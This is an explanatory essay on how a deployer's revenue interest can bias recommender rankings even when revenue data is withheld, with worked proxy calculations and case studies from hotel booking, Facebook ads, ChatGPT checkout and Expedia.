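# Does withholding revenue data from a recommender remove its bias toward the company that runs it?

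## How a recommender is built and where the company's interest can enter

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and ranks items for a user. Hotel booking sites, online shops, music services and video platforms use them. The company that runs the recommender (the deployer) usually earns more from some items than from others, because commissions, margins and fees differ or because it owns some of the products. That gives it a reason to show users the most profitable items even when other items would suit them better.

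One proposed safeguard, withholding, leaves the revenue signal out of the model's inputs in both training and use. The revenue signal is any data that show how much the deployer gains from an item. Withholding removes only part of the tilt toward the company, because the deployer can still reward the model for revenue, and a model rewarded this way can learn to use other information to favour items that bring in more revenue.

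Hotel search is a useful example because the company's interest is on public record. Booking.com's *How we work* (2025) describes the site's search results as a recommendation system. Hotels pay Booking.com a commission after each stay, and members of its Preferred Partner Program pay a higher one. The company acknowledges that the amount of commission can influence a hotel's place in the default order. MoneySavingExpert (2019), a British consumer site, checked 14 hotel booking sites and found that eight considered commercial factors in their default rankings.

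### From a search to a ranked list

When a traveller searches for a room in Lisbon for two nights in May, the site first has to find candidate hotels. *MERIT* (Quan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, narrows the field in stages (matching, pre-ranking, ranking) to keep computing costs and waiting times down. On a site such as Booking.com, only hotels with a contract can be candidates, so the deployer earns something from almost any choice the traveller makes. But it earns more from some hotels than from others, and that difference is what matters for the ranking.

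For each candidate, the model then receives a row of features. *A scale invariant ranking function for learning-to-rank*, a 2021 paper, gives an example from Hotels.com data. All hotels in a search share 16 features, including the destination, the check-in date and the user's device. Each hotel also has 14 of its own, such as room price, discount, star rating and review scores.

The deployer's interest can enter the system at four places, and these inputs are the first. Commission could be a column in the table, and a paid boost could also enter here. *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2023) describes partnership programmes in which a hotel pays a higher commission and the platform raises its rank by some factor. A site could apply that factor after the model scores the hotels, so a promise to withhold revenue data has to cover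 the final ranking formula as well as the model.

The second place is the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model is trained to predict. The Hotels.com data cover 56 million searches that ended in a booking, with up to 25 hotels per search, each labelled as booked or not. Fliggy's labels distinguish no click, a click without an order, and a click with an order. These labels contain no commission figure, but they record what people did on the deployer's own site, not how good the stay was. A hotel that offers a lower price on its own website will probably lose bookings on the platform, and a model that predicts platform bookings will score it lower, although the traveller would be glad to know about it. *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites*, a summary of research by the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim, reports that such hotels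 do get worse positions. Lost bookings would be enough to produce this pattern without any commission data, though they may not be the whole explanation.

Labels can also reflect sales more directly. Quan and colleagues built an index of hotel quality for Fliggy from nine indicators. Four concern service and presentation, such as how often a hotel refuses orders or the quality of its pictures. The other five concern sales, conversion and room inventory, and include the hotel's total sales (gross merchandise value). Total sales are not the same as the platform's cut, but the two rise together where the platform takes a percentage. Fliggy's model uses the index as both an input and a label, so deleting it only from the inputs would still leave the model being trained to place high-index hotels near the top.

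The third place where the company's interest can enter is the training objective, the quantity that the model is trained to maximize. Hotels.com trained its model to give the highest score to the hotel that the traveller went on to book. Fliggy multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted chance of a booking. Either objective could include revenue with a small change. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes a hotel ranking that combines relevance with price and the commission percentage. In *Economic Recommender Systems*, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) found 135 papers on recommenders that use price, profit and related economic ideas.

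The system sorts the Lisbon hotels by score and shows the list. The traveller's clicks and any booking go into the logs, and the logs train the next version of the model.

The fourth place where the company's interest can enter is the decision to release that next version. Engineers regularly propose changes, such as a new feature or a different model, and the deployer decides which to release. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb tests proposed rankers. A proposed ranker first runs against old search logs, which takes an hour or two and is not very accurate. Promising rankers go on to interleaving, in which each user sees a single list merged from the old and new rankers, and bookings show which ranker supplied the better hotels. The last step is an A/B test, or launch test, which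 assigns visitors at random to the old or new version and compares the results over several weeks.

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a ranking policy π turns features into a list, users respond with some outcome O, and a function f converts that outcome into a number. The value V(π) is the expected size of that number, and the test estimates

τ = V(π₁) − V(π₀),

the gain of the new policy over the old one. Everything depends on f. Airbnb's target metric is conversion, the rate at which visits lead to bookings. A deployer could equally let f count the commission on each booking. Its engineers might never touch a commission figure while building the ranker, and yet the changes that survived testing would be the ones that raised commission.

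*Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019) reports that Amazon's product search weighed more than 100 variables, which had never included a listing's profitability to Amazon. People who worked on the project told the newspaper that retail executives wanted to add profitability, that company lawyers refused, and that profit was instead added to the metrics used in launch tests. Amazon denied changing its ranking criteria to include profitability, but confirmed that long-term profitability is one of several metrics it considers when testing new features.

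### User value, revenue and the tilted target

Three letters help to keep these matters apart. For a given traveller and a given hotel, U is user value: how good the hotel is for that traveller, apart from anything the deployer earns. R is the revenue signal, for instance the commission in euros. X stands for the permitted features, which are all the inputs the model may still read once the deployer has withheld R. A deployer that cares about both the traveller and its own income pursues a tilted target,

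Y = U + λR,

where λ is the weight that revenue receives. If λ is zero, the target is user value alone.

Take two invented Lisbon hotels. The first has a user value of 70 points and pays €15 in commission; the second has a user value of 66 and pays €25. With λ at zero the first hotel ranks higher. With λ at 0.5, so that a euro of commission counts for as much as half a point of user value, the first scores 77.5 and the second 78.5, and the order flips. In general a better-paying hotel B overtakes a better hotel A when

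λ > (U_A − U_B) / (R_B − R_A),

which for this pair means any λ above 0.4. A small λ therefore reorders hotels that were nearly tied and leaves clear winners where they were. That makes it hard to notice from outside, and each single swap costs the traveller little, although a site that handles millions of searches collects the difference every time.

A company can behave as though λ were above zero even if no engineer has written λ down anywhere. This happens if its formula contains only predicted bookings but it releases only those changes that raise commission. λ describes what the system as a whole rewards, so inspecting the model's inputs cannot establish that λ is zero.

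Self-serving bias is any departure of the ranking shown from the ranking U alone would give that favours items that earn the deployer more. Abdollahpouri and colleagues similarly distinguish user-oriented recommenders from those that serve several parties. In a user-oriented system, an item that the user likes at least as much as another never gets a lower score. A system that also serves other interests can violate that ordering.

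Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, support using U as the benchmark. In their model of consumer choice, ranking products by their appeal to buyers, excluding the effect of position on sales, gives consumers the largest total surplus. Their ranking index also has a separate weight for products that the platform prefers, similar to λ. However, their definition of bias is narrower. They allow a platform to lean toward sellers' revenue in general, and call it biased only when favouritism leaves consumers and sellers together worse off than they need be. A site that ranked all expensive hotels higher could therefore be unbiased by their definition, but it would be biased relative to U if expensive hotels also bring in more commission.

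A profitable item can rank high without self-serving bias, because U and R can rise together. Haupt (2026), in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, gives the example of a platform whose own products come with more reliable delivery. Shoppers may prefer those products, and a ranking by user value would then put them near the top. Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets of 50 ranked products and found that favouritism and shopper preference can produce the same average rank. The platform's products averaged rank 14 when the platform strongly favoured them and they had no hidden advantage in appeal. They also averaged 14 when there was no favouritism but platform ownership was strongly linked to qualities that shoppers value and researchers cannot see.

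The same difficulty arises with real hotel data. The Danish authority collected the results of 785 searches on a large booking site in 2020. Only 37.1% of the hotels it found paid a higher commission for a permanent boost, but they filled 85.5% of the places on the first page. Since the site sells the boost as a way to climb the list, payment surely accounts for some of the gap. But hotels with more reviews, which have probably had more guests, also buy permanent boosts more often. The authority controlled for price, review scores and number of reviews, and still estimated that a typical hotel in a large city would move from position 397 to position 114 by buying both a permanent and a temporary boost. It could not observe actual demand for each hotel, and it warns that this may distort the estimate.

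The definition also determines what counts as success for withholding. If well-paying hotels stay near the top after the deployer removes R, the safeguard may have failed, or travellers may like those hotels. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the ranking with U.

### The origin of withholding and the case for it

The idea of withholding data to remove bias comes from research on discrimination by algorithms. A bank that wants its lending model to ignore race can delete race from the model's inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it as the view that an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes. They note that it began as a baseline for other methods. It matches the ban on disparate treatment in American law, which covers both intentional discrimination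 and decisions that rest explicitly on a protected attribute (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021). The standard objection, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) raised in *Fairness Through Awareness*, is that other features can encode the attribute.

Haupt applies the idea of unawareness to platforms. The protected attribute is whether the platform itself sells the product, and unawareness requires that this not affect the ranking directly. Haupt extends the argument to AI shopping agents, whose providers may earn affiliate fees on what the agent puts in the basket.

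A lender may discriminate through habit or old data without gaining anything by it. A deployer, however, makes money whenever R still influences the ranking, so it has a standing motive to leave open the other routes by which R can reach the ranking.

There is still a good case for withholding. The deployer only has to shorten the list of inputs, and needs no causal model, experiment or agreed measure of user value. Withholding a commission rate probably harms users little, since the rate itself does nothing for a guest. The case for withholding ownership is less clear, because if the platform's own goods really do arrive more reliably, a model without data on the seller may underrate them.

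Withholding is also easy to check. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls unawareness "extremely simple to guarantee", and an auditor with access to the code and the data tables can confirm it by reading them. Haupt's alternative requires much more work from a company. The company has to log every session and store a snapshot of its ranking policy, and should preferably randomise the order of results for a small share of traffic, so that it can estimate how each product would sell in each position.

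Withholding revenue data does end explicit weighting. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey that judges unawareness generally insufficient, acknowledges this. If the score depends on X alone, two hotels with identical features get identical scores whatever they pay, and a hotel that raises its commission and changes nothing else keeps its place. This would matter on a site that sells boosts, because hotels could no longer buy rank that way. In an online choice experiment run by the Danish authority, boosts attracted customers significantly better than discounts did, which suggests that a hotel with money to spend does better to buy rank than to cut its prices. However, the guarantee covers only a change in R on its own. Hotels that pay for boosts are more often large, expensive or part of an international chain, and a model can detect these differences.

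## Features that stand in for revenue

A proxy is a permitted feature that can stand in for the revenue signal because it is correlated with it. Hotel size can be a proxy, since larger hotels pay for boosts more often. The better such features predict revenue, the more of the original bias they can restore, and in a simple case a short calculation gives the exact amount.

### How a predictor rebuilds a missing input

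Suppose the deployer trains a model to predict the tilted target Y = U + λR from the permitted features X. Under the common squared-error rule, which penalizes each prediction by the square of its miss, the best possible prediction is the average of Y among items with the same features. Statisticians write this average as E[Y|X]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[Y|X] = E[U|X] + λE[R|X].

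Even without a revenue column, the model's best score includes λ times the average revenue of items with the same features. Nobody has to design this term, because training lowers prediction error, and an implicit estimate of R lowers that error whenever λ is above zero and X predicts R. If λ is zero, the term vanishes, no matter how closely the features track revenue.

To see how large the term is, let R be 1 for high-margin items and 0 for the rest, and let p be the proportion of high-margin items. Write q for E[R|X], which here is the probability that an item with features X is high-margin. When the model could read R, the revenue term gave high-margin items an advantage of λ. After withholding, their average advantage is

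λ × (E[q|R=1] − E[q|R=0]).

The bracket is the remaining share, the fraction of the original average advantage that survives withholding. Among items with the same features, R averages q, so the average of q × R over all items equals the average of q². It follows that

E[q|R=1] = E[q²] / p  and  E[q|R=0] = (p − E[q²]) / (1 − p).

Subtracting one from the other gives (E[q²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)). The top of this fraction is the variance of q and the bottom is the variance of R, so

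remaining share = Var(E[R|X]) / Var(R).

This ratio is the R² of regression analysis (where R does not stand for revenue), the fraction of the variation in revenue that the permitted features explain. It is 0 if they don't help predict revenue and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The result holds for any two revenue values, because the units cancel. With many values, the ratio gives the average rise in the revenue term per extra euro of revenue, as a fraction of λ.

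An invented shop has 200 items, half of them high-margin. A fast-delivery flag is on 90 of the 100 high-margin items and on 20 of the others. Of the 110 items with the flag, 90 are high-margin, so q is 0.82 for each of them. Of the 90 without it, 10 are high-margin, so q is 0.11. The average q is then 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.747, for high-margin items, and about 0.253 for the others. With λ at 1, the average advantage falls from 1 to about 0.495. Withholding revenue data therefore removes only about half of the tilt, because the delivery flag still partly identifies the high-margin items.

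The remaining half of the boost goes to a slightly different set of items. The 20 low-margin items with fast delivery now get a boost, and the 10 high-margin items without fast delivery lose most of theirs. The preference for high margins has become an exaggerated preference for fast delivery, which is harder to object to and gives sellers a reason to pay for faster shipping.

Halving the tilt helps users. In the Lisbon example, the difference in commission was worth 5 points, enough to overcome the better hotel's 4-point lead in user value. If the permitted features reveal only half of that difference, the higher-commission hotel gains 2.5 points and the better hotel stays on top. The better hotel would still lose its place if its lead were only 2 points.

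### Many weak proxies

Suppose the shop also has a free-returns flag, which is as common as the delivery flag in each margin group and independent of it within the group. The probability that an item is high-margin is 95% if it has both flags, 36% if it has only one, and 1.5% if it has neither. The remaining share rises from 0.495 to 0.67, and a third flag of the same kind raises it to 0.79. For the best predictor, an extra feature never lowers the share, although a flag that duplicates another doesn't raise it.

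Features that look harmless can add up in the same way. A flag on 60% of high-margin items and 40% of the others leaves a remaining share of only 0.04 by itself. Twenty such flags, again independent within each margin group, leave 0.49, about as much as the delivery flag. A deployer could therefore delete its one obvious proxy and still have about the same remaining share as before.

Researchers who study discrimination call this problem redundant encoding. Dwork and colleagues list it among discriminatory practices, describing a decision-maker who replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They point out that months or years of online activity can reveal a user's sexual orientation even after a site deletes the profile fields for it, and that this can happen without anyone recognizing it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity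 in Supervised Learning*, call fairness through unawareness, which means ignoring protected attributes, ineffective for this reason.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain when a model will use a proxy for a forbidden trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group about access to tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Group membership predicts claims because it reveals genetic risk, and it would probably not predict them in a model that controlled for that risk. They consider such proxies "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden trait has predictive power that no permitted data can capture more directly. Removing the obvious proxies then leads the model to use less intuitive ones. Revenue in a tilted target meets their condition by construction, because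 the quantity the model predicts includes λR, which the item's quality cannot account for.

Lenders often screen their models' inputs one at a time, which can miss weak proxies that work together. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a more careful version of this screening. The test marks a feature as a proxy if some range of its values makes membership of a protected group likely enough. The threshold is based on a Bayes factor, which is how common those values are inside the group divided by how common they are outside it. In the invented shop, if high-margin items are the group, the delivery flag has a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. In one of Sharma's illustrations, the cutoff is a 95% probability of membership, which requires a factor of 19 when the group makes up half the population. The delivery flag would pass that test, even though half of the tilt survives through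 it. Each of the twenty weak flags has a factor of only 1.5. Sharma leaves the threshold to the practitioner, but one low enough to catch them would probably also exclude much of a typical feature list.

Sharma's test detects a kind of bias that the remaining share can miss. Suppose a badge appears on a tenth of the high-margin items and on nothing else. The average remaining share is only 0.05, but every item with the badge is certain to be high-margin and keeps an advantage of 0.53 over items without one. If the badge marks the deployer's own brand, the recommender heavily favours those few products even though the average is small.

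### A measured case

Facebook once withheld several kinds of user data from an advertising tool. The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. After fair-housing groups sued, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and the "interested in" field. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both tools the same deliberately skewed lists, drawn from voter records, and compared the results.

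With a list of only women, the original tool delivered an advertisement to an audience that was 96.1% women, and the modified tool delivered it to one that was 91.2% women. With a list of men, the audience was over 99% men for the original tool and over 95% men for the modified one. The difference in gender makeup between the two lists' audiences was roughly nine-tenths as large with the modified tool as with the original.

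Facebook does not report delivery by race or party, so for these the researchers estimated what percentage of a large list of known voters fell inside each audience. The table shows how far the percentage for the group on the source list exceeded that for the opposite group.

| Source list | Original tool | Modified tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 45.0 points | 50.0 points |
| White voters | 25.1 points | 25.4 points |
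| Democrats | 19.8 points | 16.4 points |
| Republicans | 21.9 points | 22.0 points |

In three of the four rows, the gap did not shrink. These figures are weaker evidence than those for gender, because the voter lists covered only a small part of each audience, and when the researchers repeated the race test with 20 new pairs of lists, the modified tool was slightly less skewed than the original. Online behaviour was enough to recover most of what the deleted fields had contained, and the researchers did not think Facebook had implemented the change incorrectly.

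The result partly applies to revenue, because a positive λ makes revenue useful for a recommender's task, much as a list of only women made gender useful for the tool's. The nine-tenths figure does not transfer, since it depends on how much Facebook knew about its users. A recommender can have even more complete knowledge of its items.

### Item vectors as carriers

Many recommenders take an item's identity as an input. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), industrial systems identified items by arbitrary numbers, such as "book #892", for much of the past two decades. For each number, the model learns a separate embedding, which is a list of values that training adjusts until they help predict how users respond to that item. *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026) describes these numbers as the most direct way for a model to memorize differences in behaviour between items without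 needing descriptive features to explain them.

Revenue usually varies little for a given item. A hotel's contract sets its commission rate, and a shop knows its margin on each product. If the permitted features include the item's identity, and identity determines revenue, then E[R|X] is R and the remaining share is 1. The model then doesn't need a descriptive proxy such as delivery speed or price.

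Suppose the deployer in the Lisbon example deletes the commission column but still trains the model on the tilted targets of 77.5 and 78.5. The model learns each hotel's average past target, which is still 77.5 for one and 78.5 for the other, so the hotel that pays the higher commission still ranks first.

Item vectors also make each hotel's identity one of its features. No two hotels then have identical features, so the guarantee that such hotels get identical scores never applies. A hotel that raises its commission keeps its old place only until the next training run, when its new targets include the higher payment.

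In practice, an item's identity may not explain all the variation in revenue, because commission in euros varies with the length and price of a stay, even at the same hotel. If a tenth of the variation occurs within items, identity alone can explain at most 0.9 of the total. Features such as price may then explain part of the rest. A new hotel has no past targets, so its vector contains little information of any kind.

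In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely item vectors track popularity, which the model never receives as a feature. They trained LightGCN, a widely used recommender model, on the film ratings in MovieLens-1M. They then drew a line from the average vector of unpopular films to the average vector of popular ones. A film's position along that line had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. They attribute this to the way training works. Each recorded interaction pulls the item's vector toward the user's vector, so popular films get many pulls toward the average user. The data always contain popularity because it is a count of training events. Revenue would leave a similar trace only if the labels or the objective contained it.

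Newer systems often replace arbitrary item numbers with semantic IDs, which build an item's representation from pieces that it shares with similar items. In *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), for instance, all jazz videos could share the same top-level vector. A shared vector can store only the average revenue of its group, so it can capture differences in revenue between groups but not within them. The differences between groups could still account for much of the variation if the deployer's products form their own group. Deployers also have a reason to keep a separate vector for each item. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) found that models with item IDs did better where memorization helped and models with semantic IDs did better where generalization was needed, and that combining the two improved performance.

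Replacing item numbers with text descriptions may not hide each item's identity either. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) turned film plots into vectors with six off-the-shelf language models, then tried to match them to the right films using separately written descriptions. They scored the matching by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Among 5,000 films, the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. When the researchers rewrote the plots without names and other identifying details, the scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.37, but predictions of users' ratings got worse. The study was about privacy, but a recommender could also use a description that identifies a film to infer what the deployer earns from it, if it had enough data to learn each item's revenue from its text.

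### Proxies that also help users

If every proxy were useless to users, a deployer could delete them all and lose nothing. Fast delivery is plainly not useless. Write F for the delivery flag, with F = 1 for items that have it. The difference it makes to the predicted target has two parts:

E[Y|F=1] − E[Y|F=0] = (E[U|F=1] − E[U|F=0]) + λ(E[R|F=1] − E[R|F=0]).

The U bracket is what the flag predicts about value to the user, and the λ term is what it predicts about the deployer's income. In the invented shop with λ at 1, the income part is 0.82 − 0.11, or 0.71. If items with fast delivery are worth 0.3 points more to users, the model gives the flag a weight of 1.01, more than three times what users would want. Deleting the flag removes both the 0.71 of bias and the 0.3 of useful information. For an internal contract code that means nothing to shoppers, the user part would be zero, and shoppers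 would lose nothing if the code were deleted. Sharma gives a similar example from lending, where the length of a credit history can stand in for age but also helps to predict repayment.

Instant Checkout in ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to separate a feature's value to users from its value to the company. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced the feature on 29 September 2025. Users could buy a product without leaving the chat, and the merchant paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI promised that the fee did not influence product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in them. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked the merchants by availability, price, quality, whether they were the primary seller, and whether they had Instant Checkout enabled. OpenAI said this was "to optimize the user experience".

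These statements are compatible, because choosing a product and choosing a seller are separate steps. *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, was updated to clarify this distinction. But in the choice of seller, the checkout flag is a nearly perfect proxy for the fee. If two shops sell the same running shoes and only one has Instant Checkout, the flag identifies the shop that would pay OpenAI a fee on a sale in the chat. Removing the fee from the ranking's inputs would hide almost nothing, so the remaining share would be close to 1.

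That does not prove that OpenAI favoured merchants for their fees. The remaining share is the fraction of a bias that remains after revenue data is withheld, and if OpenAI gave revenue no weight, there was no bias. OpenAI's reason is also plausible, since paying inside the chat saves the user several steps.

Later reports give that reason less support. According to Walmart's Daniel Danker, cited in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*, conversion was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than for those that sent shoppers to Walmart's own site. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) reports that several people involved with Instant Checkout said it did not drive sales. Conversion is only a rough guide to user value, and Danker's figure covers one retailer and two groups of purchases that may not be comparable. Still, if shoppers had found the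 button very convenient, they would probably have used it more.

OpenAI dropped this form of checkout within six months. The company explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) that the initial version was not as flexible as it wanted, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on product discovery.

While the feature ran, no one could have told from sales and ranking data alone whether the flag's weight reflected convenience or income, because the flag and the fee occurred together. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar general result. Different underlying structures can produce identical statistics for the prediction, the outcome and the protected attribute, so no test based only on those statistics can distinguish the structures. OpenAI could have separated convenience from income by waiving the fee for a random set of merchants,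 or by hiding the button from a random set of users and measuring those users' satisfaction.

The delivery flag is easier to judge, because some low-margin items have it and some high-margin items lack it. Every high-margin item earns the same revenue, so if those with fast delivery have a higher average target, the difference must come from user value. Prince and Schwarcz apply the same comparison to the insurer, and it requires someone to keep the revenue data. The data is also needed for one method of correcting the ranking, which trains the model with revenue included and then sets revenue to the same constant for every item when scoring. A deployer that erased the revenue signal everywhere could not make the comparison or use this correction.

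## Training labels recorded under a tilted ranking

A model trained only on clicks or bookings, without revenue data, can still favour profitable items if an earlier ranking placed them near the top. More people saw those items there, so more people clicked on, bought and reviewed them, and the new model learns from that record. Paid placement can have the same delayed effect. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) notes this about sponsored products on Amazon.

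### A two-slot example

Suppose a site shows two items, A and B, and 10% of the people who look at either one buy it. A pays the higher commission, so the old ranking puts it in the top slot, where every visitor sees it, while only half look at the second slot. After 1,000 visits, the logs contain 100 purchases of A and 50 of B, or 10% and 5% of visits.

The deployer now removes commission from the inputs and trains a new model to predict purchases. If the model can identify the items, it predicts a 10% chance of purchase for A and 5% for B, and A stays ranked first. The next 1,000 visits produce the same numbers, so retraining doesn't correct the mistake.

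A could even be the worse item. If only 6% of the people who look at A buy it, the logs show 6% for A and 5% for B, and A still comes first. Write c for the share of lookers who buy an item and v for the viewing chance of a slot, which is the chance that a visitor looks at it. B overtakes A only when

c_B × v₂ > c_A × v₁.

With viewing chances of 1 and 0.5, B has to be more than twice as attractive as A.

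Proxies can also preserve the old ranking's advantage for high-margin items. In the invented shop, 90 of the 100 high-margin items and 20 of the 100 others have fast delivery. Suppose the old ranking shows every high-margin item in a top slot and every other item in a second slot, and 10% of the shoppers who look at an item buy it, whatever its margin or delivery speed. The average recorded purchase rate is then 9.1% for items with fast delivery and 5.6% for the rest. A model that uses only the delivery flag, with no revenue in its objective, learns this difference and gives high-margin items an average advantage of 2.5 points. This equals the remaining share, 0.495, times the 5-point gap in the logs.

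### Randomized hotel lists at Expedia

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in the list on how people respond to it. Ordinary logs tend to exaggerate it, because sites usually put better items higher, and those items would get some of their extra clicks in any position. Randomly ordering the list separates the effect of position from that of quality. Expedia released data on hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about a third of which showed hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these randomly ordered searches.

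Even in the random lists, shoppers clicked far more often near the top. After adjusting for price, stars, review scores and other details, Ursu found that hotels in the first five positions had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than hotels in position 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 1.4 points for positions 11 to 15. Shoppers clicked on the average hotel in a random list only about 4% of the time, so these differences are large.

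In the random lists, a hotel's position had no detectable effect on whether a click led to a booking. About 7% of clicks did, and the rate was practically the same for the top five positions as for position 21 and below. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of much more than half a percentage point. Under Expedia's own ranking, clicks near the top were more likely to lead to bookings, which Ursu attributes to Expedia placing more relevant hotels there.

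This suggests that a model trained on whether people booked after clicking would learn little of the old position effect. But position affects which hotels people click, so a model trained on which of the displayed hotels people booked, as the Hotels.com model was, would learn the effect unless its engineers corrected for it.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, though Ursu argues that comparisons between positions remain sound. The experiment also doesn't show that Expedia favoured hotels that paid it more. Hotel commissions in the industry ranged from 10% to 25%, but Ursu says rankings are usually learned from past clicks and purchases, hotel characteristics and how well the hotel matches the shopper.

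Ursu attributes the position effect to the effort of looking further down the list. In many lists, an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel pushed the hotels below it down one place without changing their order, and shoppers clicked on those hotels less. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* found a second cause in experiments with real incentives, the belief that higher-placed products are better. The paper's results show that briefly randomizing a list can't separate the effect of this belief from that of effort, presumably because shoppers still assume the site has sorted the list by quality.

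In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2022) used 51,510 of the random-order searches and also found that a high position adds more clicks and bookings for hotels that are cheaper or more appealing overall. A deployer therefore creates fewer misleading clicks by promoting an unappealing hotel for its commission than by promoting one nearly as good as its rivals. A small λ promotes hotels of the second kind, because it reorders only hotels that were almost tied.

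### What repeated retraining does

Once the new model's ranking produces the data for the next model, the system has a feedback loop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated such a loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Their 100 simulated users chose items according to their own tastes and each item's rank. After ten start-up rounds, the researchers retrained each recommender in each of the remaining 90. Every recommender except a random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have. The effect grew over the rounds without making users better off. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, the effect soon faded.

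In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Another, ItemKNN, shifted some purchases to niche items. The changes were mild on music data, and in both datasets concentration rose more slowly over time.

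Neither simulation includes commissions, but both show that popularity can lead to more popularity. A hotel that became popular early because of a paid boost would probably benefit in the same way. However, the slowdown suggests that this advantage would eventually level off, and its size would depend heavily on the recommender.

A feedback loop also distorts tests on old logs, such as Airbnb's first screening of new rankers. Chaney and colleagues warn that these tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the data. In the two-slot example where A is the worse item, the logs contain 60 purchases of A and 50 of B, so a ranker that puts A first matches them better. A deployer could therefore reject an unbiased ranker before any user had tried it.

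### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting, the standard correction for position bias, gives more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to see. The propensity is the chance that a user sees the item. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed the method for search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

The method begins with a simple model of behaviour. A user looks at position k with probability v_k, and a user who looks at the item there clicks with probability c. The chance of a click is v_k × c. In training, each click at position k counts 1/v_k times, so an item's expected weighted clicks per search are

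v_k × c × (1/v_k) = c,

and position cancels out. In the two-slot example, each of A's 100 purchases counts once and each of B's 50 counts twice. Both items now have 100, and the model has no reason to prefer A. The deployer doesn't need to know that A was on top because of its commission, only that it was on top.

The method does require an estimate of how likely users are to look at each position. Joachims and colleagues estimated these viewing chances with a swap experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result of each list with the result at a random position between 1 and 21 before showing the list. If a result draws half as many clicks at position 4 as at position 1, users look at position 4 half as often. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every viewing chance by the same number doesn't change which ranker scores best.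 The lowest estimate was about 0.12, so a click at that position was given a weight of about eight.

The researchers then trained a weighted ranker on 21 days of clicks from the engine's usual rankings. In a live interleaving test against an unweighted ranker trained on raw clicks, it won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. In their simulations, extra data barely improved the unweighted ranker, while the weighted one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete relevance ratings. Collecting more clicks under a tilted ranking therefore doesn't remove the tilt.

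Weighting makes results noisier when data are scarce, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate them. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but a cap brings back some of the old advantage. With a maximum weight of 5, an item with a 0.12 chance of being viewed gets credit for only 60% of its appeal.

### Where weighting fails

If nobody looked at an item, it has no clicks to weight, and 1/v_k is undefined. This is a practical problem for hotels that don't pay for boosts, which can end up hundreds of places down the list, where few travellers would look. The only remedy is to show such hotels to some users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends showing more varied content where predictions of a user's tastes are uncertain, which would improve learning and spread exposure more fairly. Some users will see worse results while the system learns.

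Weighting also assumes that position affects only whether people look. If they trust the site's order, a top position can also change their opinion of the item. Suppose this trust raises A's purchase rate among people who look from 10% to 12%. The logs show 12% for A and 5% for B, and the weighting turns these into 12% and 10%, so A keeps an advantage it gained from promotion. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections, which subtract an amount as well as rescale. Here the deployer would subtract the two percentage points, if it could measure them.

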